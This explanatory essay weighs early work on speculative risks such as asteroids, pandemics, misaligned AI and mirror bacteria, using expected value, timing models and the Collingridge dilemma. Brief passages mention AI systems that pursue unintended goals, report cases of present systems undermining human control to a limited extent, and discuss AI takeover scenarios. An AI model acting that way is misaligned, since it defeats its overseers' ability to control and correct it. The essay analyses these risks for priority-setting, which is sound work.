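# Early work on speculative risks, and the track record of pandemic preparedness advocacy

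## What is early work on a speculative risk, and why do people dispute it?

A speculative risk is a possible harm that nobody has observed and no well-tested model describes, so people must estimate its probability mainly by argument. Mirror bacteria, for example, would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. No laboratory has made one, but some biologists fear that they could evade immune systems. Early work is research, capacity building or advocacy that begins well before most people expect the harm or accept that it is real, such as a call to restrict research on mirror bacteria decades before anyone could build them. Supporters expect early work to cost little compared with the disaster it might avert. Critics reply that argument is a poor substitute for evidence, and that the same money would do more good against harms already under way.

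Some businesses already have to plan for events that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes how American insurers must estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The paper sorts possible catastrophes into events that have occurred, events that someone has imagined but nobody has seen, and events that nobody has imagined. An analyst who works only from past events falls into what the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the assumption that nothing can be worse than the worst thing on record. Imagined events are difficult to assess because they have no past frequency, so someone has to judge how probable they are.

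### The vocabulary of the dispute

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. Such wide disagreement is unsurprising when there are no past cases to check estimates against.

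A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) uses the record of epidemics since 1600 to estimate that one as intense as COVID-19 should now occur about every 59 years.

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated future outbreaks and estimated that respiratory pandemics would kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. That average includes many years with few deaths and a few catastrophic ones.

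Marginal value is the value of one more unit of work, given the work people are already doing. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known asteroids wider than a kilometre, with about 50 left to find. It lists 11,373 known asteroids wider than 140 metres, with about 14,000 left to find. A new telescope could therefore find few more of the largest asteroids but many more mid-sized ones.

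An effort's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The physicist Leó Szilárd helped to warn President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, but the committee that followed does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme, according to a summary of Katja Grace's case study in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015).

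### From asteroids to mirror bacteria

Some early work is much harder to defend than the rest. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, a page from a research project on the future of AI, gives six features that pick out the hardest cases:

- **Novelty.** The event is unlike problems that people have seen before.
- **Low scientific concern.** Highly credentialed scientists are not very worried.
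- **Complex prediction.** The forecast is more complicated than, say, the basic physics of climate change.
- **Narrow solution.** The response would be of little use if the problem never arose, which rules out basic research and general capacity building.
- **Low feedback.** The effort is a single shot, with few chances to learn from results along the way.
- **Early action.** Work begins fifteen years or more before the predicted event.

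The project made the list to find past efforts that resemble work on AI safety. Some people had suggested that AI safety has all six features and that very few successful efforts have had all of them. The shortage of successes might mean that such efforts tend to fail, which would be a reason for pessimism, or only that hardly anyone has tried.

The table below roughly applies the list to four dangers. Misaligned AI means AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend and that, in the worst case, humans cannot control.

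| Feature | Asteroid impact | Natural pandemic | Misaligned AI | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Low scientific concern | No | No | Not any more | Opinion divided |
| Complex prediction | No | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow solution | Yes | Mostly not | In part | In part |
| Low feedback | No | In part | In part | Yes |
| Fifteen years or more ahead | Yes | No date to aim at | Disputed | Probably |

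Asteroids have two of the features, though nobody doubts that asteroids hit the Earth. Novelty, scientific concern and complexity bear on how good the evidence for a danger is. Narrowness, feedback and lead time have more to do with how hard the work is to get right. A thoroughly documented danger can still need a specialised remedy prepared long in advance, so a scale from well evidenced to speculative should be based on the quality of the evidence.

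Asteroids are at the well-evidenced end of that scale. An object about 10 km across is the most likely cause of the dinosaurs' extinction, and smaller ones struck at Tunguska in 1908 and Chelyabinsk in 2013. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) simulated five million near-Earth objects over 150 years and counted three collisions with the Earth. For the roughly 22,800 real objects thought to be wider than 140 metres, that rate implies about nine impacts in 100,000 years. Because the estimate rests on only three collisions, one more or one fewer would change it to about twelve or six. Still, an estimate from 1958, when astronomers knew of far fewer such objects, was about half as high, which is close agreement for an event this rare. Researchers also get steady feedback on their work. Astronomers found about 10,000 of the 40,000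 known near-Earth asteroids in three years, according to the European Space Agency's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025), and in 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft tested asteroid deflection by striking a small asteroid moon, which changed its orbital period by 33 minutes.

Natural pandemics are similar to asteroid impacts in that they recur. Marani and colleagues collected data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and, for the 182 whose duration and death toll are known, measured intensity as deaths per year divided by world population. They found that the probability of an epidemic falls only slowly as its intensity rises, so very bad ones are less rare than a short record would suggest. The rate also changes over time. The expected interval between epidemics as intense as the 1918 influenza was about 91 years at the time and is about 400 years now, but it could shrink again if new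 diseases emerge from animals more often.

Their best-known figure, a 38% chance of living through a pandemic like COVID-19, assumes a lifetime of 100 years and a death rate eight times the recorded one, to represent COVID-19 without any intervention. With the recorded death rate, the same calculation gives about 82%.

People who defend work on speculative risks often cite pandemic preparedness as an early warning that came true. Predicting another pandemic took little more than a history of epidemics, though predicting the pathogen and the date would have taken more. The success of that forecast is therefore weak evidence that anyone can foresee a danger that has no history.

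Engineered pandemics have no such history, so they are more speculative. Carpenter and colleagues treat an attack with an AI-designed biological weapon as an imagined event. They draw the argument for concern from the writer Holden Karnofsky, who reasons that few people both know how to make such a weapon and want to use one, but that AI could give would-be attackers the experts' skills. This argument doesn't show how often such attacks would happen. Several AI companies still tightened their safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), either because a new model had set off early-warning alerts or because they could not rule out that further tests would show it had crossed a danger threshold.

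Misaligned AI is harder to classify because the evidence is changing. Kauk describes the question of AI and human extinction as having moved from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate, so "low scientific concern" no longer describes it well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports growing evidence of the capabilities an AI system would need to undermine human control, and cases in which present systems have used them to a limited extent. It also judges that present capabilities are insufficient for a full loss of control. Researchers therefore still have to extrapolate from the capabilities they can observe to the catastrophe itself.

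Mirror bacteria are the most speculative of the four. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that chemists have made mirror-image proteins and nucleic acids and some of the machinery of a mirror cell, but no organism that reproduces itself. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* cites expert estimates that one could exist within the next few decades. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that a speaker at a September 2025 workshop said significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. For now, biologists must infer from the chemistry how such a microbe would fare in soil or in a human body.

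### Three separate questions

A person who objects to early work may mean that the danger is not real, that work now would not reduce it, or that the money and people would be better used elsewhere. People often fail to distinguish these objections, and a small calculation shows why the distinction matters.

Suppose a danger has a 1% probability and would kill 100 million people, and a programme costing a billion dollars would cut that probability by a tenth. The expected saving is 0.01 × 0.1 × 100 million, or 100,000 lives, at $10,000 each. If the programme would cut the probability by only a thousandth, the expected saving is 1,000 lives, at $1 million each. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree a hundredfold about the programme's cost per life saved. Whether either price is worth paying depends on what a billion dollars would buy elsewhere.

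People easily mistake evidence on one of these questions for evidence on another. COVID-19 proved that a severe pandemic could happen in the twenty-first century, but it did not by itself prove that earlier preparation had saved lives, much less that it had been the best use of the money. Szilárd was right that a chain reaction could produce a bomb, but that does not show how much his warnings changed.

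People also sometimes call a danger a fantasy when their objection is about priorities. Someone who would rather spend the money on malaria can argue for that without denying the danger. Hardly anyone denies the danger from asteroids. It is real, and surveys plainly help, because none of the asteroids found so far has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth. Nugent and colleagues estimate that knowing this removes between 38% and 55% of the estimated probability of an impact. The remaining dispute is over how much more to spend on the rest of the risk.

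### Four kinds of work

Early work takes different forms, and an argument for one may not hold for another. Research is meant to establish whether a danger is real and how it would unfold. Capacity building provides people, laboratories and institutions that can respond to many problems. Specific countermeasures are tools for one threat. Public advocacy is meant to change what governments, scientists or citizens do.

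At the National Academies' workshop, James Wagstaff wanted a research agenda to narrow the gap between experts' assessments of the risk, while Romy Chakraborty thought it premature to settle on measures to reduce that risk. These positions are compatible, because thin evidence is a good reason to do research and also makes it hard to choose a remedy. Research can also be useful by showing that a danger is not real, a result that would make a specific countermeasure worthless.

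A proposed test for mirror life is an example of a specific countermeasure. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a proposal by researchers at the universities of Strathclyde and Durham to add fluorescent probes to a sample and measure which way the emitted light twists. The researchers have run no experiments yet, and they call the threat "low-likelihood but high-severity". They can try the probes on ordinary cells first, which would give them some feedback without anyone creating a mirror organism. But the finished detector would be useful only if mirror organisms existed and their chemistry resembled that of ordinary life closely enough for the method to work.

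Advocacy requires more of other people than research does. In *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise governments to explain the danger to the public, choose analogies carefully and prepare for misunderstanding. Explaining a hypothesis commits nobody to much. RAND's call to prevent mirror life before the opportunity passes is a larger request, because restrictions have drawbacks even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Philip Dawson, another speaker at the workshop, held that mirror molecules offer significant benefits and few risks, and a badly drafted ban could cover them as well as mirror organisms. But if the opportunity to prevent mirror life is closing, waiting for the research to finish could mean missing it.

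Judging by the list from AI Impacts, early work seems riskiest when the solution is narrow. Supporters can reduce this risk by choosing research or general capacity, which keep some of their value if the forecast is wrong, but these may not prepare them for the threat that comes. More hospital beds help in most epidemics, for example, but changing an asteroid's course takes a spacecraft designed and tested for the purpose.

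## Why might work done before the evidence be worth more than work done after it?

People who prepare for a distant danger know little about the form it will take, so they may prepare for the wrong thing. But some useful work takes decades to pay off, so it can't be left to the last minute. The philosopher Toby Ord weighed these two facts in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss.

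### Ord's reasons to wait and to start

Ord's main reason to wait is nearsightedness, the loss of value when people work on a threat they don't yet understand well. Suppose someone spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. It may turn out that AI was not the greatest danger, that another part of the problem mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation was the better approach. In any of these cases, that person would have achieved more by working later, with better information. Other things being equal, then, an hour of work is worth more the closer it is done to the time of the danger.

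Ord gave four reasons to start early. One is course setting, which means changing the direction of a larger effort. If a movement is training specialists in one threat when it needs generalists, every year of delay adds to the waste. Another is self-improvement, such as earning a degree, running an organisation better or gaining political influence. These gains last with little upkeep, so people who make them early have more years to use them.

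Growth is work that increases the amount of work people can do later. Money invested at a few percent a year above inflation buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. But if that hour brings in one hour of somebody else's work, and that contribution grows by 10% a year, it would take 48 years to reach a hundred hours, or about 25 years at 20%. Ord expected growth to level off once the most easily interested people had joined, and warned that a movement that expands too fast may change its values or collapse.

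The last reason is serial depth, the number of stages that must be done one after another. Builders cannot start the second storey of a skyscraper before the first, and research with many such stages may not go much faster if a thousand people join in the final year. Ord was least certain of this reason. The business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most, which doesn't support starting decades ahead.

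Ord concluded that the best early work creates general-purpose capacity, which stays useful even if the forecast is wrong. He guessed that specific research done too early could have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later, while early work on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. He called both figures "quite plausible" but did not calculate either. In a survey of 174 experts from around that time, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and a subgroup of leading AI researchers put the date at 2050. For a timeline of 25 to 35 years, Ord recommended mostly course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, and more research on specific dangers after that.

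He allowed some exceptions. Early specialist research can show whether a danger is credible, give a subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers, and keep a movement from becoming too abstract to survive. A reader similarly replied that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, while people who only talk about research attract others who want to talk. If so, some early research is also a form of growth, and the activities covered by Ord's two guesses overlap.

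The careers organisation 80,000 Hours came to much the same view in *Even if we can't lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something*. It accepts that hardly anyone in the 1920s could have acted directly on nuclear weapons policy, but argues that people could have trained experts, improved relations between states and made governments better at forecasting. It also imagines a memo in 2050 announcing that smarter-than-human AI will arrive within five years. By then it would be too late to start building expertise, contacts and well-run organisations from nothing. The argument is persuasive for general capacity of this kind, but less so for an institution built around one predicted technology.

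### Cotton-Barratt's model

Another of Ord's readers noticed that the essay had left out how a person's share of the work depends on when the danger arrives. If it might arrive in ten years or in fifty, a person who starts now will do a larger share of all the work in the ten-year case, because fewer other people will have had time to join in. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled this idea in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015).

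The model needs a rule for how the chance of success depends on the amount of work, which Cotton-Barratt had worked out in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He imagined a problem with a threshold: researchers solve it once they have done enough work, and not at all before. Nobody knows where the threshold is, even to within a factor of ten. Suppose that it lies somewhere between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, and that each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain it. Then 100 researcher-years give a one-in-three chance of success and 1,000 give two in three. In general, if the threshold lies between *a* and *b*, the chance of success after *x* units of work is

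ln(*x*/*a*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*)

so the chance rises with the logarithm of the work. The value of one more unit is the slope of that curve, which is proportional to 1/*x*. In the example, an extra researcher-year adds about 0.14 percentage points to the chance of success when the total is 100, and a tenth of that when the total is 1,000.

Here *x* is all the work people will have done by the time they need the solution, including work not yet started. If the danger comes soon, *x* will be small and each unit of work will count for more. Cotton-Barratt compared a "soon" scenario, in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with a "later" one, in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. He asked researchers at the institute to estimate four ratios.

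| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | How likely each scenario is | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance, soon ÷ later | How well work done now would fit the problem when it came | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work, later ÷ soon | All past and future work on each problem | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Past work, later ÷ soon | Work already done on each problem | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

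The direct-work version of the model assumes that extra work today has no effect on how much other people do. The value of work on the soon scenario, relative to the later one, is then the product of the first three ratios:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The soon scenario is about a fifth as likely as the later one. But people can predict what it would look like a little better, and it will receive a tenth as much work in total, so an extra unit of work on it is worth about three times as much. With the other medians unchanged, extra work on the soon scenario is worth more unless that scenario is less than a fifteenth as likely as the later one.

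In the growth version, work breeds more work. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the total effort on each problem grows exponentially, so that anyone who adds 1% to the work done so far also adds 1% to the total at every later date. Under the logarithmic rule, an extra 1% raises the chance of success equally whether the total is 100 researcher-years or 10,000. The deadline therefore stops mattering. What matters is how large an addition one unit makes to the work already done, and three times as much work had gone into the later problem:

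0.22 × 3 = 0.66

Now work on the later scenario is worth about one and a half times as much.

The two versions give different results because they make different assumptions about future workers. In the direct-work version, future workers will do most of the work on the later problem anyway, so a contribution today matters less. In the growth version, today's contribution brings in some of those workers, so a long wait doesn't make it less valuable. Relevance also drops out of the growth formula, which leaves only the odds and the small amount of past work on the soon problem. Cotton-Barratt chose assumptions that err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that neither scenario is worth several orders of magnitude more than the other, and that there was a weak case for giving the soon scenario more attention than it was getting.

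The estimates are too scattered for a stronger conclusion. Using the lowest estimate for every ratio gives a direct-work result of 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. Perhaps no single researcher would endorse either extreme combination, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the answer. Apart from the probabilities, each ratio had only five estimates, which the researchers gave without discussing them first. Whether to trust a calculation with such inputs is itself disputed.

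The result also depends heavily on the logarithmic rule. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt offered some evidence for the rule: the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly in a straight line while research spending has grown exponentially. But he also cited Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted the leading contributors to scientific fields and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in young ones. AI safety was certainly a young field in 2015. Under a square-root rule, marginal value falls as 1/√*x*, which reduces the factor of 10 to 3.2 and the direct-work result from 3.3 to about 1.0. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy usually assumes logarithmic returns, but has modelled those of the charity evaluator GiveWell with marginal value falling only as 1/*x*^0.375.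 That exponent would reduce the result to about 0.8, though returns on grants to charities may be a poor guide to returns on research.

Cotton-Barratt had another reason, which doesn't depend on the formula, to think that people neglect early scenarios. Suppose a danger can reasonably be given a 1% chance of arriving soon. In most of the other 99% of cases, people will look back and think the chance was obviously close to zero, so it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste of time.

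Cook and Corlouer (2022) built on this comparison in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which calculated when funders should spend their money on making advanced AI safe. They tentatively recommended that funders collectively spend at least 5% of their capital each year, when the rate was at most 3%. In most cases, though, their best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than spending the interest and keeping the capital.

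Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. The research group agrees that the 2027 scenario is the most neglected, but adds that a later date gives people time to gather resources and understand the problem. Two of its researchers estimated that, if humans kept control of AI, the future would be worth 29% and 54% more with automation by 2035 than by 2027. Focusing on 2027 is therefore better only for people who could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by that much more in that scenario. Forethought thinks this may well be true of experienced researchers who can start at once, but probably not of funders, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a short time. The researchers warn that they might have ranked the dates differently if they had made their estimates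 on another day.

### The value of finding out

Early research can also be worth doing because it informs later decisions. Economists call this the value of information, and a small decision tree shows how it works.

Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real. A protective programme would cost $1 billion. If the danger is real, the programme would prevent $6 billion of harm, and otherwise it would achieve nothing. A study costing $20 million would settle the question. A government has three choices:

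- Do nothing, with a value of zero.
- Start the programme now.
  - Danger real (10%): a gain of $5 billion after costs.
  - Danger not real (90%): a loss of $1 billion.
  - Expected value: a loss of $400 million.
- Pay for the study, and start the programme only if the danger is real.
  - Danger real (10%): a gain of $4.98 billion after all costs.
  - Danger not real (90%): a loss of $20 million.
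  - Expected value: a gain of $480 million.

On present evidence, the study is well worth funding even though the programme is not. Someone can therefore think a danger is probably imaginary and still want to pay for research on it. Nine times out of ten the study will find nothing to worry about, but it will still have been worth the money, because nobody could have known the answer beforehand.

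Real studies can be wrong. Suppose this one detects a real danger 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. An alarm would then mean a 47% chance that the danger was real, which is enough to justify the programme, and the expected gain would be $290 million. A worse study might detect a real danger 60% of the time and raise a false alarm 50% of the time. An alarm would then raise the probability only from 10% to about 12%. The programme needs a probability of at least one in six to break even, so the government would do nothing whatever the result, and the $20 million would be wasted. Information has value in this sense only if some possible result would change a decision.

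This is a problem for the most speculative risks. There are no mirror bacteria to observe, so early studies of them may be more like the weak study than the perfect one. Delay can also reduce the expected gain. If there were a 30% chance that waiting for the perfect study would make the programme too late, the expected gain would fall from $480 million to $330 million. The study would still be the best choice here, but a slower study or a faster-moving danger could change that.

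### The Collingridge dilemma

Delay can make a new technology harder to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the problem in 1980. Early on, people can still change the technology but know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. Once the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the effects become clear only as people use the technology on a large scale, and by then firms and users have adjusted to it and have an interest in keeping it.

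People often cite the dilemma as a reason to act early. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), for example, argues that governments should prepare for the possibility of conscious AI before there is proof, while institutions and AI designs are still flexible. But the other half of the dilemma is that governments understand little about a technology early on, which is much the same problem as Ord's nearsightedness. If they regulate then, they may forbid the wrong thing. The argument is stronger for building the capacity to govern, which is the index's main recommendation, than it would be for detailed rules about conscious machines.

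*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two responses to Collingridge's dilemma. Governments can keep regulation flexible enough to change as they learn, or researchers can try to predict early on how a technology might affect society. Collingridge himself put much of his effort into remedies that also have to start early but don't require a good forecast. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer decisions that they could later correct. For instance, a system of many small units leaves more choices than one that depends on a few large, expensive plants.

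Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but often milder than it sounds. The UCLA article points out that a new technology may do harm in familiar ways. Car makers sold millions of polluting cars before governments made them reduce emissions, but the pollutants were ordinary chemicals and regulation eventually caught up. Collingridge thought nuclear power was the clearest case of his dilemma, yet the article counts civilian nuclear power as a success overall, even after Chernobyl, because operators could build precautions into a small number of plants.

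According to the article, control is easier when the risk comes from scientific research itself, and harder when the harm would arise in a new way or when the technology is diffuse and loosely defined. By these standards, mirror bacteria are a mixed case. They would do harm in an unprecedented way, but a laboratory would have to make them first, so there is a small group of people to regulate. AI is a better example of what Collingridge feared, because it is diffuse and already widely used.

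### Did people follow Ord's advice?

In January 2026 Toby Tremlett revisited Ord's advice in a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement of people who try to do the most good with their time and money. Ord had written his essay largely for this movement. Tremlett asked whether the movement had divided its resources correctly since 2014, or should have put more into funding, power, general expertise and the size and cohesion of its community. Readers could vote in an accompanying poll on whether it should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research.

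The few comments under the essay were cautious. Mjreard thought that the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and had several times drained people and money from projects that were helping it grow. But Mjreard was reluctant to be very confident, since that would mean questioning "a pretty marked success". Ulf Graf suggested that the movement might have learned from the School for Moral Ambition, which had persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre thought that people who expect dangerous AI soon had more influence on the debate than their view deserved. None of them compared what the movement had spent on growth with what it had spent on research, so the comments don't show whether people took the advice or whether it was good.

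Two months later, Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gave a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. This is close to the 2040 median he had cited for human-level AI in 2014, although the two milestones are not the same. The median date was now 12 years away instead of 26, so by his original reasoning specialised research should have become more valuable relative to growth.

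Even so, he thought people working on AI risk were probably neglecting projects that need five years or more to pay off. He had once decided there was no time to write another book, because it would take about five years to have much effect. On reflection, he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value. One commenter, who gave a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years, replied that most people should still plan for early AI. The commenter's reason was that work aimed at a near deadline usually remains useful if the deadline is distant, while the reverse is less often true.

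## Can an expected value be trusted when little evidence supports the probability?

The calculations in favour of early work multiply a very large loss by a guessed probability. One bad guess may do little harm, but if people always worry more about one kind of danger than another, they will direct more money to it. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, gave a reason to expect this pattern even among people who reason well.

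### Why worry collects on unclear dangers

Garfinkel begins the post *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* by observing that people who study existential risk tend to worry more about dangers that are harder to analyse. In *The Precipice*, for example, Toby Ord ranks engineered pandemics above nuclear war and climate change, and calls misaligned AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book".

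Suppose someone hears about several dangers and gives each a 10% probability of being a major threat to human survival. A clear answer about any one of them would then have a 90% chance of being reassuring. Climate researchers can get much of the way to a clear answer because they have tested models and records of past temperature changes. People studying misaligned AI in 2022 had to rely on abstract arguments, loose analogies and the behaviour of systems very different from the ones they feared. Worry about climate change will therefore probably fall while worry about misaligned AI persists, even if neither is a major threat to human survival.

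Garfinkel compared this to playing two slot machines. Each machine either always pays or never pays, and the player gives each a 10% chance of being the paying kind. The player can't see the payouts but can research the machines. The first has a model number, so the player can call the manufacturer and will probably learn that it never pays. The second has no markings, so its chance stays at 10%. A player who learns that the first machine never pays should keep pulling the second machine's lever, even though that machine probably never pays either.

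In the same way, people can rationally give most of their attention to the danger they understand least, even though they expect to look over-worried later. If they think a danger is 10% likely to be real, conclusive evidence would rule it out nine times in ten and confirm it the tenth time. Their average credence would still be 10%, so the extra worry is not a mistake. But a danger may rank high on a list of worries only because nobody has managed to study it properly.

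One commenter thought 10% was much too high a starting point. Many ideas prompt the thought that they might threaten human survival, and the commenter expected about 99% of them to look implausible on closer study. Even if those kept a 1% probability and the rest proved certain to kill everyone, the starting credence should be no higher than

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.02

or 2%. Elsewhere in the comments, Garfinkel explained that he meant the 10% only for the most plausible dangers. He would give less than 1% to the idea that a collapse of honeybees could end humanity. But he thought 10% might have been reasonable for someone who first heard about overpopulation around 1970, when many serious people feared it. He also accepted that his argument needs the list of plausible dangers to be short. With enough slot machines, the player would eventually find one that had a model number and also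 paid.

Putting the probability at 10% rather than 2% makes a programme's expected value five times as high. The choice between those figures depends on which past scares a person thinks the new danger resembles, and analysis of the danger itself can't settle that.

### Shrinking a rough estimate

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that people who calculate the value of good works should trust their results much less than they do. One of his examples is a website that ranks beers. To stop a beer with a few enthusiastic reviews from reaching the top, the site adds ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the average for all beers, to every beer's record. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

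The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what a person would expect before seeing the evidence about a particular case. Research programmes have no review counts, so Karnofsky proposed using the likely size of the error in the estimate instead. If the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution, the best adjusted figure is an average of the prior and the estimate, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance. For a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this simplifies to

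adjusted estimate = estimate ÷ (1 + error²)

where "error" is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate.

Projects differ so much in value that it helps to measure them in powers of ten. On this scale, 0 is a project of typical value, 1 is a project ten times as valuable, and 3 is one a thousand times as valuable. A standard deviation of 1 means that about two-thirds of projects have between a tenth of the typical value and ten times as much. Suppose someone estimates that a programme against a speculative risk has 1,000 times the typical value, or 3 on this scale.

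- If the error is 1, the adjusted estimate is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, which is a median of about 32 times the typical value.
- If the error is 3, the adjusted estimate is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3, which is a median of about 2 times the typical value.

The expected values are higher than these medians because a few projects do enormously well. They are about 119 times the typical value for the firmer estimate and 22 times for the shakier one. On the same assumptions, a project that nobody has assessed has an expected value of 14 times the typical value, so the shakier estimate of "1,000 times" raises the expected value by only about half.

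The problem gets worse when donors choose among many estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose ten projects are all worthless and each estimate has a standard error of one unit. On average, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 units. Donors who search widely for the most valuable cause, and include causes with very rough estimates, should expect the same kind of disappointment.

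The right amount of shrinkage depends on the prior, and people disagree about that too. David Barry, a reader of the post, gave the example of a charity that saves a life for $100, supposing that only 5% of charities do better. If the middle 95% of charities span a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, a typical charity saves a life for about $4,500. If they span a factor of ten, a typical charity does so for about $260. Charities that treat diseases have records from which to estimate this spread, but programmes against unprecedented disasters have almost none.

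Ord replied to Karnofsky in the comments. He agreed that people should adjust their estimates towards a prior, but thought that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior was suitable for extreme cases. The log-normal prior in the example above gives a project only about a one-in-a-billion chance of being worth a million times the typical one, which nearly rules out such projects before anyone looks at the evidence. A single bell curve also poorly describes work on a speculative risk, which may be worth a great deal if the danger is real and almost nothing if it isn't.

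Karnofsky didn't claim to have the correct prior. He trusted his intuitions more than the formula, and thought that with rough inputs the formula could be less accurate than an honest hunch. His argument is therefore a good reason to discount an advocate's figure of 1,000, but it can't be used to work out the correct figure.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Shrinkage can also make a danger look larger. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered reports that put the probability of a catastrophe at some minute figure. Such a report gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

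P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. A reader thinks the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the reader should put the total risk at about a thousand times the calculated figure.

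A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Careful work in physics can also contain errors. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

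*Probing the Improbable* uses particle accelerators as its main example. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis had relied partly on the survival of the Earth and the Moon, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet however rare such planets were. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so in this case fixing the mistake didn't raise the estimated risk.

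The argument is a problem for anyone who dismisses a danger with great confidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of collider risks below 10⁻⁴⁰. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to justify that figure as an overall probability. A claim that a disaster is impossible has the same weakness, since it means only that P(X|A), the probability of the disaster if the reasoning is sound, is zero.

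The possibility that an argument is wrong also weakens confident predictions of disaster. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe but has a 20% chance of being wrong, in which case the chance of catastrophe would be 5%. The overall probability is then about 80%. Moderate estimates change much less, so the formula is little help to someone choosing between 2% and 10%.

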